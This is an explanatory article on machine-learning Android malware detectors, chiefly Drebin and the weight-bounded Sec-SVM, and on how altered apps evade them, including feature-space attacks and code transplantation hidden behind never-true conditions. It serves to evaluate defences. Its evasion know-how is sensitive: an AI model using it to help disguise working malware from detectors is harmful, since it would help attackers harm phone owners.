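# Hardened Android malware detectors and how they fared against working adversarial apps

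## How a Drebin-style detector decides, and what counts as a working attack

Android malware is software that harms the person who installs it, for example by sending text messages to premium-rate numbers or copying data off the phone. Android lets people install apps from third-party markets as well as the official store, and anti-virus companies find thousands of new malicious samples a day, far more than analysts can examine by hand. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples of malicious and benign apps to sort new ones.

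Malware authors who know or guess what a classifier looks for can alter a malicious app until it passes as benign but still does its harm. Researchers call this evasion, and over the past decade they have designed a series of detectors to resist it. They first tested most of these detectors by changing the numbers that the classifier reads, which is quick and requires no app. Whether the detectors also resist apps that install and run is a separate question, and the answer depends on a few definitions that papers do not always share.

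### From app file to feature vector

An Android app is packaged as an APK, a type of zip archive. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that two of the files inside matter most for detection. The manifest lists the app's screens and background services, the permissions it requests, the hardware it needs and the system messages that can start it. The classes.dex file holds the compiled code (bytecode), including all the app's own methods, its calls to the operating system (API calls) and any web addresses the programmer wrote into it.

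Much of the research on hardened detectors starts from Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2017) describe in *Drebin*, a paper they first presented in February 2014. The detector reads both files without running the app and collects text strings in eight sets.

| Set | Read from | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Manifest | Hardware components | Telephony, GPS, camera |
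| S2 | Manifest | Requested permissions | SEND_SMS |
| S3 | Manifest | Names of app components | A service name that several variants of one malware family share |
| S4 | Manifest | Filtered intents (system messages the app listens for) | BOOT_COMPLETED, which fires after a restart |
| S5 | Bytecode | Restricted API calls | Calls that Android allows only with a permission |
| S6 | Bytecode | Permissions both requested and used | SEND_SMS, if the code also contains a call that needs it |
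| S7 | Bytecode | Suspicious API calls | getDeviceId(), Runtime.exec() |
| S8 | Bytecode | Network addresses | IP addresses, hostnames, URLs |

Drebin then gives every distinct string in the data its own position in a list, which had about 545,000 positions in the original evaluation. It represents each app as a vector x, with a 1 at each position whose string the app contains and a 0 everywhere else. Nearly all entries are 0, so the arithmetic is fast. Arp and colleagues reported that Drebin took less than a second per app on an ordinary computer and about ten seconds on a phone.

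The feature list grows with the data. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detector on apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and got between 1.2 and 1.5 million features for each year. About 89% to 94% of these were component names and network addresses, strings that a developer chooses and can change without affecting what the app does. A subset about a thousand times smaller gave similar accuracy. Most of the vector is therefore easy to alter and unnecessary, which is one reason some later defences work by selecting features.

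Drebin analyzes an app without running it (static analysis), so it cannot inspect code that the app downloads or decrypts after it starts, a limit Arp and colleagues acknowledged. Demontis and colleagues excluded such attacks from their study, arguing that heavy obfuscation leaves its own traces and calls for a detector that monitors the app as it runs. The hardened detectors that followed mostly address attackers who leave the app readable to static analysis but change its contents.

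### The linear score

Drebin classifies with a linear support vector machine, one of the simplest learned models. Training assigns every feature a weight w, positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points towards a benign app, plus one constant b, the bias. The score of an app is

f(x) = w·x + b

Since x contains only ones and zeros, w·x is just the sum of the weights of the features that the app has. Demontis and colleagues count an app as malware if f(x) ≥ 0. (Arp and colleagues compare the sum with a threshold t, which comes to the same thing with b = −t.) To find the weights, training minimises

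½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

over the labelled apps, where yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app. The sum penalises apps that land on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it, the ½ w·w term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets the balance between the two. Nothing in this objective refers to an opponent. If one benign-looking string separates the training data well, the optimiser is free to give it a large negative weight.

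An invented app with five possible features shows what follows from that. The weights are made up, with a bias of −1.0.

| Feature | Weight | Original app | Same app, one address added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission SEND_SMS | +0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| API call getDeviceId() | +0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Intent BOOT_COMPLETED | +0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Settings screen common in benign apps | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Web address common in benign apps | −1.2 | 0 | 1 |
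| **Score f(x)** | | **+0.9: malware** | **−0.3: benign** |

The altered app still does everything it did before, including requesting the SMS permission, reading the device's identifier and starting itself after a reboot. One extra string with a large enough negative weight outweighed all the other features. The settings screen alone would have left the score at 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, and the app would still have been flagged. The size of a feature's weight thus limits how far it can move the score, and Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin that Demontis and colleagues proposed, caps that weight.

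### Altered vectors and altered apps

The calculation in the table is a feature-space attack because it changed a 0 to a 1 without altering an app. A problem-space attack alters the APK itself, and researchers call it realizable when the result is a valid, working app. In *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022) call feature-space attacks theoretical and problem-space attacks physical. They attribute the popularity of theoretical attacks partly to researchers' lack of knowledge of Android.

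An attacker who finds a feature vector that evades the detector may still be unable to build an app that matches it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why. It writes feature extraction as a function φ that maps an app z to its vector x = φ(z). For software, φ has no inverse. Many different apps share one vector, because Drebin records that a string occurs but not where it occurs or what the code does with it. Other vectors match no app. Set S6, for instance, holds permissions that an app both requests and uses, so no app can have SEND_SMS at 1 in S6 and at 0 in S2. An attack that changes only the vector can produce this impossible combination and still be counted as a success.

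An attacker working with images avoids most of this trouble, because they can compute how the score responds to each pixel and adjust it slightly. A manifest has no such gradient, since a permission is either in it or not.

Changing a real app can also alter features the attacker did not target. An added API call, for example, needs valid arguments and any imports it depends on, and these add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for those that change only because the app must remain valid. If x is the original vector and δ is the change the attacker wants, the finished app has the vector x + δ + η, where η holds the side effects. In the invented app, suppose the code around the benign web address also asks for the phone's location, and that this sixth feature has a weight of +0.5. The score rises from −0.3 to +0.2, and the detector flags the app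 again. Side effects follow no particular direction, so they can also lower the score.

Researchers disagree about how well an attacker can predict these effects. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that computing the exact effect of a software change in advance is generally infeasible. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reply in *DroidBreaker* that, for Drebin, an attacker can tabulate which features each change adds or hides, and that simple string matching is enough to build the table. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Pierazzi and colleagues' 2019 attack copied large pieces of code from one app into another (software transplantation), while DroidBreaker makes small edits with few dependencies, which are far easier to predict.

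Feature-space tests still have a use. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack on an app can exist only if a feature-space attack on its vector also exists. A defender who could show that no permitted change to the vector evades the detector would therefore be safe from real apps too. But that guarantee covers only the permitted changes, and published tests usually limit these with a perturbation budget, the largest number of features the attacker may change, which the experimenter chooses. An early Android attack by Grosse and colleagues stopped at 20 features, but a real malware author has no reason to stop there if the app still works. Feature-space results can therefore mislead in both directions, because the tests include vectors that no real app could have and exclude changes that a real attacker could easily make. Berger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which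 feature-space attacks on Android detectors were poor proxies for attacks on actual apps.

### Four requirements, two of them in dispute

An attack must do more than alter a feature vector to count as working. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that the designer of a problem-space attack should specify, and most later work on Android refers to their list.

*Available transformations* are the ways the attacker can automatically add, remove or modify an app's content. Many attacks only add content, because adding is less likely than removing to damage the malicious function.

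*Preserved semantics* means that the altered app still does what the original did. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two apps as equivalent if they pass the same tests. A claim of equivalence is therefore only as strong as the tests behind it. This affects how far published success rates can be trusted, because the survey by Berger and colleagues lists many attacks whose designers ran no functionality test, and others whose designers checked only that the app installs and starts.

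*Plausibility* means that the altered app looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement, though Pierazzi and colleagues argue that code copied whole from real apps is plausible by construction.

*Robustness to preprocessing* requires the change to survive ordinary clean-up before the classifier sees the app. Grosse and colleagues, for instance, added single entries to the manifest. This preserves behaviour, but a simple check for permissions the code never uses would remove some of them. Pierazzi and colleagues' notation defines a robust app as one that clean-up leaves unchanged.

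They define an attack as a search for the sequence of available changes that lowers f(x + δ + η) the most while the app meets the other three requirements.

Scano and colleagues accept the requirements on transformations and semantics but reject those on preprocessing and plausibility as strict conditions. They point out that no machine-learning malware detector to date includes the clean-up steps that earlier authors called trivial. Finding unreachable code by static analysis is hard and error-prone, they argue, so attacks that a filter could undo in theory still work in practice. On plausibility, they borrow an argument from research on images, where critics looked for a convincing case in which an attacker needs the change to be imperceptible and found none. Fooling a classifier is a separate goal from fooling an analyst. They add that nobody has tested the plausibility claims on people.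 The 2019 attack hides its added code behind conditions that an analysis program cannot easily resolve, which is itself a form of obfuscation, and nobody has asked analysts whether such apps look normal.

The objection to requiring plausibility seems right here, because a detector that passes a malicious app has failed, whatever an expert might notice later. The argument against requiring robustness to preprocessing is weaker. Nobody has yet built a preprocessing filter, but a defender could, at least for easy cases such as unused permissions. A success rate from an attack that ignores preprocessing therefore applies to the current detector and may not hold for the next version.

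### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues divide this knowledge into the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In a white-box test, the attacker has the features and the weights and can work out which strings would lower the score most. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit apps and look at the output. Grey-box tests fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the features, gather similar apps and train a stand-in for the real detector.

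Researchers define these categories differently. Pierazzi and colleagues' black-box attacker has no details of the target but knows roughly what kind of features it uses. Scano and colleagues let theirs query the detector and see its score, which reveals more than a verdict of "malware" or "benign" alone.

The white-box test matters most for judging a defence. Pierazzi and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A detector that holds up only while its weights are secret could fail if they leak.

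### Detection, false alarms and attack success

The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of malware that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign apps that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, because lowering the threshold can raise the detection rate at the expense of more false alarms. Arp and colleagues therefore report both rates for Drebin, which detected 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

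A false positive rate of one per cent gives 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 benign apps. If the same batch contains 1,000 malicious apps and the detector catches 940 of them, analysts face 1,940 alarms, more than half of them false. With 10,000 malicious apps in the batch, the same detector would raise 9,400 correct alarms and the same 1,000 false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, therefore depends heavily on how much malware the testers put into the data. Comparing detection rates at one fixed false positive rate avoids this dependence.

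The attack success rate is the share of initially detected malware that the detector classifies as benign after the attack. Leaving out malware that the detector already missed makes sense when measuring an attack, since nobody needs to disguise an app that already passes. When measuring a defence, however, it hides those earlier misses. Pierazzi and colleagues had 5,952 malicious apps in their test set. Before any attack, their version of Drebin detected 5,330 of them and their version of Sec-SVM only 4,108. If, for illustration, an attack succeeded against half of the detected apps in each case, both detectors would have the same attack success rate, but Drebin would still detect 2,665 apps and Sec-SVM only 2,054.

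| | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in the test set | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Detected before any attack | 5,330 (89.5%) | 4,108 (69.0%) |
| Missed before any attack | 622 | 1,844 |
| Still detected if half the attacks succeed (invented) | 2,665 (44.8%) | 2,054 (34.5%) |

Both detectors would have an attack success rate of 50%, and yet the hardened one would let through some 600 more malicious apps. To draw level, Sec-SVM would have to hold the attack to about 35%. The number that matters to a phone's owner is the detection rate multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, and papers that report only the second factor leave readers to look for the first. (The gap in this example may overstate the cost of the hardening. Each detector ran at its own decision boundary, with no common false positive rate, and Pierazzi and colleagues put part of Sec-SVM's loss down to minor training problems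 in their implementation.)

Drebin misses more malware when the test apps are newer than the training apps. Daoudi and colleagues trained and tested within the same year and measured detection rates of 92% to 97% for Drebin on their recent apps. Scano and colleagues tested on later apps than they trained on, and their Drebin found 85% of the unaltered malware in one dataset and 77% in the other.

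A last correction accounts for apps that evade the detector but no longer work. The functional rate is the share of altered apps that pass a stated test of preserved behaviour, which can range from checking that the app installs to comparing its run-time behaviour with the original's. Scano and colleagues multiply the attack success rate by the functional rate. Their black-box attack on Drebin succeeded on 94% of the apps in one dataset, and 92% of a sample of 50 altered apps passed the behaviour test, so the corrected rate is 86%. This calculation assumes that apps which evade Drebin work as often as altered apps in general. The sample is small because running each original beside its altered copy takes time, so a difference of a few percentage points between two corrected rates means little.

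## Sec-SVM: limiting the weight of every feature

In the invented example above, one web address with a weight of −1.2 outweighed everything malicious in the app. Demontis and colleagues designed Sec-SVM so that no single feature had that much influence. Sec-SVM is still a linear classifier and scores an app with as little computation as Drebin, but its training keeps every weight within fixed limits. An attacker must therefore change more features to move the score by the same amount.

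The limits reduce this weakness because each added benign feature cancels less malicious evidence, but they don't remove it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that added benign features can cancel malicious evidence in any linear detector.

### From sensitivity to a limit on weights

Demontis and colleagues start by measuring how far the score falls per changed feature. If x is the original vector and x′ the altered one, they define the classifier's sensitivity as

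Δf(x, x′) = (f(x) − f(x′)) / ‖x − x′‖ = w·(x − x′) / ‖x − x′‖

The bias b cancels in the subtraction. With yes/no features, the denominator is K, the number of features that differ. In the invented app, one added address lowered the score from +0.9 to −0.3, so the sensitivity to that change was 1.2.

An attacker who can change K features does best by choosing those with the largest weights. Write |w(1)| for the largest absolute weight, |w(2)| for the next, and so on. Then

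Δf(x, x′) ≤ (|w(1)| + … + |w(K)|) / K ≤ |w(1)|

The first inequality holds because K changes cannot lower the score by more than the K largest weights combined. The second inequality holds because an average cannot exceed its largest member. The largest absolute weight therefore bounds the sensitivity, so K changes can lower the score by at most K times that weight, whichever features the attacker changes.

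To compare models fairly, Demontis and colleagues scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. A single change can then lower the score by as much as 1 if one feature has all the weight, but by at most 1/d if d features share it equally, which is the best a linear model can do. Researchers had already tried to even out the weights of linear classifiers using rules of thumb. This bound justifies doing so and shows that the largest absolute weight is what should be kept small.

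A designer could keep it small by adding a penalty on the largest weight to the training objective. Demontis and colleagues instead set a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each weight, which they call a box constraint:

minimise ½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), with lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

The first part is Drebin's objective, and only the limits are new. Sec-SVM's developers chose this form because it allows different limits for different features, so a designer could let features that are hard to alter carry more weight. But in their experiments they used one pair of limits for all features, and they note that it may be very difficult to tell which features resist manipulation. Other researchers have since limited weights for a different purpose. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes SVM-CB, a detector that clips the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time.

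Shrinking all the weights and the bias together does not make a model harder to evade. If they are all divided by ten, every decision stays the same and the attacker needs as many changes as before. The training objective discourages such shrinking by penalising any training app that does not score at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. When the weights are small, an app can reach that score only if many features contribute to it.

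Suppose someone cuts the weights in the invented app example to between −0.5 and +0.5 without retraining. The three malicious features now contribute 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4, and with the bias of −1.0 the score is +0.4. Adding the web address lowers it to −0.1, so the attack still works. Suppose instead that retraining finds three more suspicious features in the app, which the old model had ignored, and gives each a weight of +0.4. The score rises to +1.6, and the attacker must add four features at −0.5 each to bring it below zero.

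### Training and choosing the limits

Demontis and colleagues train Sec-SVM by stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that improves a model in small steps, each based on a few training examples. They add one operation, a projection that puts the weights back within their limits:

1. Start from random weights within the limits.
2. Take a small random sample of training apps and find those that violate the margin, meaning yᵢ f(xᵢ) < 1. The direction of steepest increase in the objective is then approximately w − C Σ yᵢ xᵢ, summed over these apps.
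3. Move the weights a short way in the opposite direction. This raises the weights of features in the violating malware, lowers those of features in the violating benign apps, and pulls all weights slightly towards zero.
4. Set any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit. The bias has no limits.
5. Repeat with gradually smaller steps until the objective hardly changes.

The constrained problem is still convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

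The limits themselves need choosing. If they are too loose, they change nothing, and if they are too tight, the model cannot tell malware from benign apps. Choosing them by accuracy alone would favour loose limits, so Demontis and colleagues rank the candidates by

r = A + λS

where A is the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% without an attack. S is the average of the same rate under simulated white-box attacks with steadily larger perturbation budgets. They tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1, and scored each pair on parts of the training data that they had held back.

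They set λ to 0.01, which strongly favours accuracy. Because S lies between 0 and 1, improving robustness can add at most 0.01 to the total, so the procedure would never give up more than one percentage point of clean detection on the held-back data for a more robust pair of limits. A designer who expected frequent attacks could choose a larger λ, which might produce a different detector.

### Sparse models and secure models

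A sparse model sets most feature weights to zero and classifies apps using the few features that remain. It takes little memory, runs quickly and is easy to explain, but an attacker has only a few features to change. A secure model spreads its weight over many features, some of them redundant.

Demontis and several of the same co-authors studied this conflict in a companion paper. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), Demontis, Russu and colleagues build on a theorem by Xu and colleagues. The theorem states that training a linear classifier to withstand the worst disturbance of a given kind is equivalent to ordinary training with a particular penalty on the weights. The kind of disturbance determines the penalty:

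| What the attacker can do | Matching penalty | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Change a few features a lot | Largest absolute weight | Even weights, hardly any zeros |
| Change the vector by a limited straight-line distance | Root of the summed squares, as in the standard SVM | Moderately uneven weights |
| Change every feature a little | Sum of absolute weights | Sparse |

Malware attackers usually fit the first row, because each extra change takes work and risks breaking the app. Drebin's standard SVM is therefore best suited to a different attacker, and a sparse model suits one who hardly exists when features are yes/no. Sec-SVM keeps the standard SVM's penalty and adds limits on each feature's weight, which have much the same effect as the penalty in the first row.

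The companion paper also proposes a weighted mix of the first and third penalties as a compromise, and tests it on spam and malicious PDF files. Each test used only 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, half of them for training. As the attacker changed more words or keywords, detection fell most slowly for the model that penalised only its largest weight. The mixed penalty gave reasonable security with far fewer non-zero weights.

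To measure how evenly a model spreads its weight, Demontis and colleagues divide the sum of the absolute weights by the number of features times the largest absolute weight. With four features, weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give ¼, while four equal weights give 1. On the PDF data, this measure ranked two classifiers in the wrong order. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, but the measure also counts weights that matter only if the attacker can remove something. The same caution applies to Android, where adding features is usually safer than removing them.

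The loss of sparsity adds little to the storage Sec-SVM requires. Demontis and colleagues kept 10,000 features, so at four bytes per weight the whole model would take about 40 kilobytes.

### What the reported weights imply

Demontis and colleagues compared Sec-SVM with the standard SVM and with an earlier hardened design, a bagged SVM they call MCS-SVM. They built MCS-SVM by training 50 linear SVMs, each on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features, and averaging their outputs. A feature that dominates one model is missing from about half of the others, which must use other features instead. Since an average of linear functions is itself linear, the result is a single set of weights and takes no more computation to run than one SVM.

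The three detectors differed clearly in their largest absolute weight, averaged over ten runs. Suppose a malicious app scores +4 under each.

| Detector | Largest absolute weight | Fewest changes that could bring a score of 4 down to 0 or below |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (Drebin) | about 2.5 | 2 |
| Bagged SVM | about 1 | 4 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 8 |

These are lower bounds. A score of exactly 0 still counts as malware, so four changes of exactly 1 or eight of exactly 0.5 would not quite be enough. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can always find another feature with the largest weight, which may not be possible in a real app. Three different models would not normally give the same app the same score, either. The table shows how the limit works and does not predict how many changes an attack needs.

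Sec-SVM's selection procedure also allowed larger weights for features that point to malware than for features that point to benign apps. If the limits were +0.5 and −0.1, for example, which were both among the candidates, removing eight malicious features could bring a score of 4 down to 0, but an attacker who could only add benign features would need to add 40.

The simulated attacks reflected this imbalance. Against the standard SVM, the most frequent change was to add a call that reads the text of an SMS. Only 2.4% of the malware contained this call, and the SVM had learned to treat it as a sign of a benign app. Against Sec-SVM, the most frequent change was to remove a call that identifies the phone's mobile operator, which 46% of the malware contained. Sec-SVM pushed the attacker from additions towards removals, which are harder to make in a real app.

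### The 2017 experiment

The data came from the original Drebin collection of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many anti-virus scanners, supplied the labels. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of them, and gave the other half to a simulated attacker who had to build a stand-in model. The remaining apps, nearly 67,000, formed the test set.

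They found more than a million features and kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps. According to Herzog and colleagues, later work on Drebin-style detectors adopted this number. Component names and network addresses, which are easy to change, still made up 6,319 of the 10,000.

In the white-box test, the attacker changed the most influential features first. In one version, the attacker could only add features. In the other, the attacker could also remove features from the bytecode, but never from the manifest, because the app needs its permissions and intents to work. All detection rates are at a false positive rate of 1%.

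The standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, and Sec-SVM's fell that far after fifteen. That is 7.5 times as many changes, though Demontis and colleagues call it an improvement of about ten times. They also do not say whether the attacker who needed fifteen changes could remove features, which matters because the attacks on Sec-SVM relied on removal.

The ratio is higher than the factor of five between the two largest weights. A likely reason is that only some changes to an app lower its Sec-SVM score by the full 0.5. Additions lower it by less, and an app has a limited number of malicious bytecode features to remove.

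A detection rate of 60% is poor, and it continued to fall as the attacker made more changes. Demontis and colleagues describe Sec-SVM's performance against well-informed attackers as unsatisfying. They suggest retraining often and varying the source of the training data to keep attackers from learning the current model well enough, but this would help only against an attacker with outdated information.

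Demontis and colleagues also ran a test in which the apps themselves were altered. It used about 1,500 malicious apps obfuscated in seven ways with DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects apps against reverse engineering. The detection rate never fell below 90%, and Sec-SVM did about as well as the bagged SVM and typically better than the standard one. But the obfuscation was not designed to evade a detector, and it left the manifest mostly intact. Some of the apps were also in the Drebin collection, the source of the training data, so the test was easier than one on entirely new malware.

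### The cost without an attack

The bagged SVM detected the most unaltered malware, above 96% at a 1% false positive rate. According to Demontis and colleagues, the standard SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. A variant of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features did significantly worse. The bagged SVM also spread its weight more evenly than the standard SVM. Sec-SVM detected somewhat less unaltered malware than the bagged SVM but resisted attack much better.

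This small loss was measured on random splits of apps from 2010 to 2012, so the training data could include apps newer than those in the test set. In Pierazzi and colleagues' later implementation, Sec-SVM trailed Drebin by about 20 percentage points, though not at a fixed false positive rate. The loss caused by the limits is therefore uncertain, and the original figure is probably near the low end.

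### Whether many changes are hard to make

Apart from the obfuscation test, all these attacks changed only feature vectors. The simulated attacker could switch on any feature independently of the others, and nobody built the corresponding apps. Demontis and colleagues' case for Sec-SVM therefore also depends on the assumption that an attacker who must make many changes will find it difficult or impossible to produce a working app.

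They give several reasons for believing this. Adding a permission to the manifest is easy and does not disturb the app. Adding code that never runs is also fairly safe, but a detector could ignore such code by analysing only the methods the app can reach. The attacker would then have to change code that does run, where a mistake can affect the app's behaviour. Removing features is harder still. Hiding a suspicious call may require new calls that look suspicious themselves, and Android closes an app whose altered code fails its integrity checks. The attacker must also find out which features to change.

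These arguments are plausible if an attacker makes each change separately. But one block of code copied from a benign app can add many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's work. If fifteen features arrive together, a detector that requires fifteen changes may be no harder to evade than one that requires two. Side-effect features complicate the count further, since some may raise the score again. The 2017 experiment could not show how these effects balance. Later researchers attacked with real apps. Herzog and colleagues report that Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack found an evasive version of every malicious app in all four set-ups they studied.

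Demontis and colleagues also identified a limit that no choice of weights can overcome. In their mimicry test, the attacker knew the features but not the model. The attacker estimated from a separate set of apps how common each feature was in malware and in benign apps, then changed the malware to make it statistically more like the benign apps. For the same number of changes, this method did less damage than the white-box attack. But after many changes, the malware vectors became very similar to benign ones, even though the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest.

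If a malicious and a benign app have the same feature vector, every classifier must give them the same verdict. Demontis and colleagues therefore attribute this failure to the feature representation and conclude that designers need features that are harder to manipulate. They again argue that such extensive changes would be difficult to make without breaking the app or leaving traces, so this limit too depends on that untested premise.

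### Evenly spread explanations as a sign of robustness

Measuring robustness by attacking a detector can take thousands of steps per app, especially if the detector is not linear. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), a group that includes several of Sec-SVM's designers, asked whether robustness could be measured with less computation. They studied attributions, numbers that show how much each feature contributed to the decision on one app. They reasoned that if a detector's attributions are spread evenly over many features, changing a few features should make little difference.

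They compared three kinds of attribution. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with a feature. For a linear model it equals the feature's weight, so it is the same for every app. The second multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which leaves only the features the app has. The third, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from an empty vector to the app's feature vector. For linear models it gives the same result as the second.

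Melis and colleagues studied Sec-SVM, the standard SVM, two other linear classifiers (logistic and ridge regression) and a non-linear SVM. They used the original Drebin apps and a second dataset of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. In each of five runs, they trained on 60,000 apps. They then used full knowledge of the detector to attack the feature vectors of 1,000 malicious apps, adding features but never removing them.

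Sec-SVM was again the most robust, though it detected slightly less malware on both datasets when there was no attack. An attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it. This figure can't be compared directly with the 15 from 2017, because the typical weight limit was now 0.25 in both directions.

For example, in one malicious app that sends SMS messages to premium-rate numbers, the ten most influential features each accounted for between 3.5% and 10.4% of the total attribution under the non-linear SVM. Under Sec-SVM, all ten were between 3.4% and 3.5%. Such even attributions make Sec-SVM's explanations less useful to an analyst, because a list of the top features no longer shows which ones mattered most in detecting the app.

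Across the sampled apps, evenness and robustness tended to rise together. With the second kind of attribution and one of the two evenness measures, the correlation on the Drebin data ranged from 0.47 for ridge regression to 0.80 for the non-linear SVM. On the newer data it was weaker for the linear classifiers, from 0.18 for ridge regression to 0.61 for Sec-SVM. The plain gradient was unreliable because it is the same for every app under a linear model, and for the non-linear SVM on the newer data, the evenness computed from it correlated negatively with robustness.

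Evenness is thus a reasonable first filter for choosing between detectors, but it does not show how many changes it takes to disguise a particular app. In two of Melis and colleagues' examples, Sec-SVM's attributions were more even for the premium-SMS app than for a second malicious app, yet disguising the premium-SMS app took 31 additions and disguising the other took 39. The measure also treats every feature as a separate change, as the 2017 experiment did, so it does not show how a detector handles a single block of code that changes many features together.

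## Sec-SVM against apps altered by code transplantation

Demontis and colleagues expected Sec-SVM to resist evasion because an attacker would have to change many features and would struggle to do so without breaking the app. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on real apps in a 2020 paper. They copied code from benign apps into malware that a detector had caught, then checked whether the detector still flagged it. They did this separately for Drebin and Sec-SVM.

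### The data and the two detectors

Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps dated between January 2017 and December 2018. The apps came from AndroZoo, a research collection of Android apps from several stores. The labels again came from VirusTotal. An app counted as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. The researchers discarded apps with one to three detections, which probably made the task somewhat easier for both detectors.

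The experiment used a random 66% of the apps for training and the other 34% for testing. A random split inflates the detection rate, but it suits this experiment because it helps isolate the effect of the attack. If the test apps had been newer, some might have evaded detection because malware had changed since training, and the results could not have separated the two effects. The random split also makes the attacker's task harder, because a detector tends to be more confident about apps that resemble its training data. Running every configuration took about a month, so the experiment used only one split, and there is no estimate of how much the results would vary with another.

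For Sec-SVM, Pierazzi and colleagues trained a single-layer neural network, which computes the same kind of linear score as Drebin. It used 10,000 features, and during training they reset any weight that passed a limit. They chose this limit by starting at the largest weight and lowering the limit until the weights were about as evenly spread as in the 2017 experiment. They allowed a loss of at most 2% in AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The final limit was 0.25 according to the main text and 0.2 according to the appendix. They also checked the implementation and its performance with Demontis and colleagues, so a faulty copy of Sec-SVM is unlikely to explain the results.

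### Copying benign code that never runs

This was a white-box test. The attacker first collects pieces of code from benign apps, each with a feature that the detector strongly associates with benign apps, along with whatever it depends on. The attacker then estimates how each piece would change the detector's score, including the effect of the other features it brings with it, and adds pieces until the score is low enough.

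The attack removes nothing from the malware. Each added piece of code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs, and in principle the malicious code works as before. Demontis and colleagues had suggested that a detector could ignore unreachable code, but an analysis program cannot easily detect that this code is unreachable. Pierazzi and colleagues confirmed that the optimiser in their analysis software had not removed it.

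They also restricted the attack to keep the altered apps inconspicuous. Each piece of transplanted code could add at most one permission, and it could not be one that Android classes as dangerous. They ruled out new intent filters too, because an app that began offering to open PDF files, for instance, would behave differently from the original. A real attacker would not have to follow any of these restrictions.

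The attack had two versions. The low-confidence version stopped as soon as the score fell below zero. The high-confidence version continued until the score was within the middle half of the detector's scores for real benign apps.

### Every finished app evaded detection

Both versions of the attack succeeded against both detectors on every originally flagged app for which the attack software managed to build an altered copy. The attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, more than 50 on average.

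The 100% attack success rate excludes the apps on which the software failed. In an appendix, Pierazzi and colleagues give the share of transplantations that ran without errors, which was lower for Sec-SVM in both versions. In the last two rows below, every failure counts as a success for the defence, assuming that the published percentages apply to all the malware each detector had caught.

| | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
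|---|---|---|
| Malware detected before the attack | 5,330 | 4,108 |
| Built without errors, low-confidence attack | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Built without errors, high-confidence attack | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| Evaded detection, among apps built | 100% | 100% |
| Still detected after the low-confidence attack, counting failures | about 560 (9.4% of all test malware) | about 805 (13.5%) |
| Still detected after the high-confidence attack, counting failures | about 800 (13.4%) | about 1,100 (18.4%) |

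(The 89.5% in the second row happens to equal Drebin's detection rate before the attack, but the two figures are unrelated.)

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in the research software they used for transplantation. For example, it could not output some large apps and sometimes crashed while editing the manifest. They argue that such bugs do not limit the attack in theory. Leaving the failures out is reasonable when judging what a well-equipped attacker could do, since criminals who earn money from malware have a reason to fix their tools. It is less suitable for reporting what the experiment achieved, which was a success rate of 80.4% or 73.3% against Sec-SVM.

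The failures are also consistent with Demontis and colleagues' claim that an app becomes harder to alter correctly as the number of changes grows. The failure rate rose from 10.5% against Drebin to 19.6% against Sec-SVM in the low-confidence version, and from 15% to 26.7% in the high-confidence version, probably because more copied code gave the software more chances to fail. The increase is far too small to protect most users.

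The other uncertainty is whether the finished apps still worked. Pierazzi and colleagues argued mainly from the design of the attack, since code that never runs cannot change what an app does. They also installed and ran each altered app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. This check, which they call a smoke test, would reveal serious damage but could not cover everything the app does.

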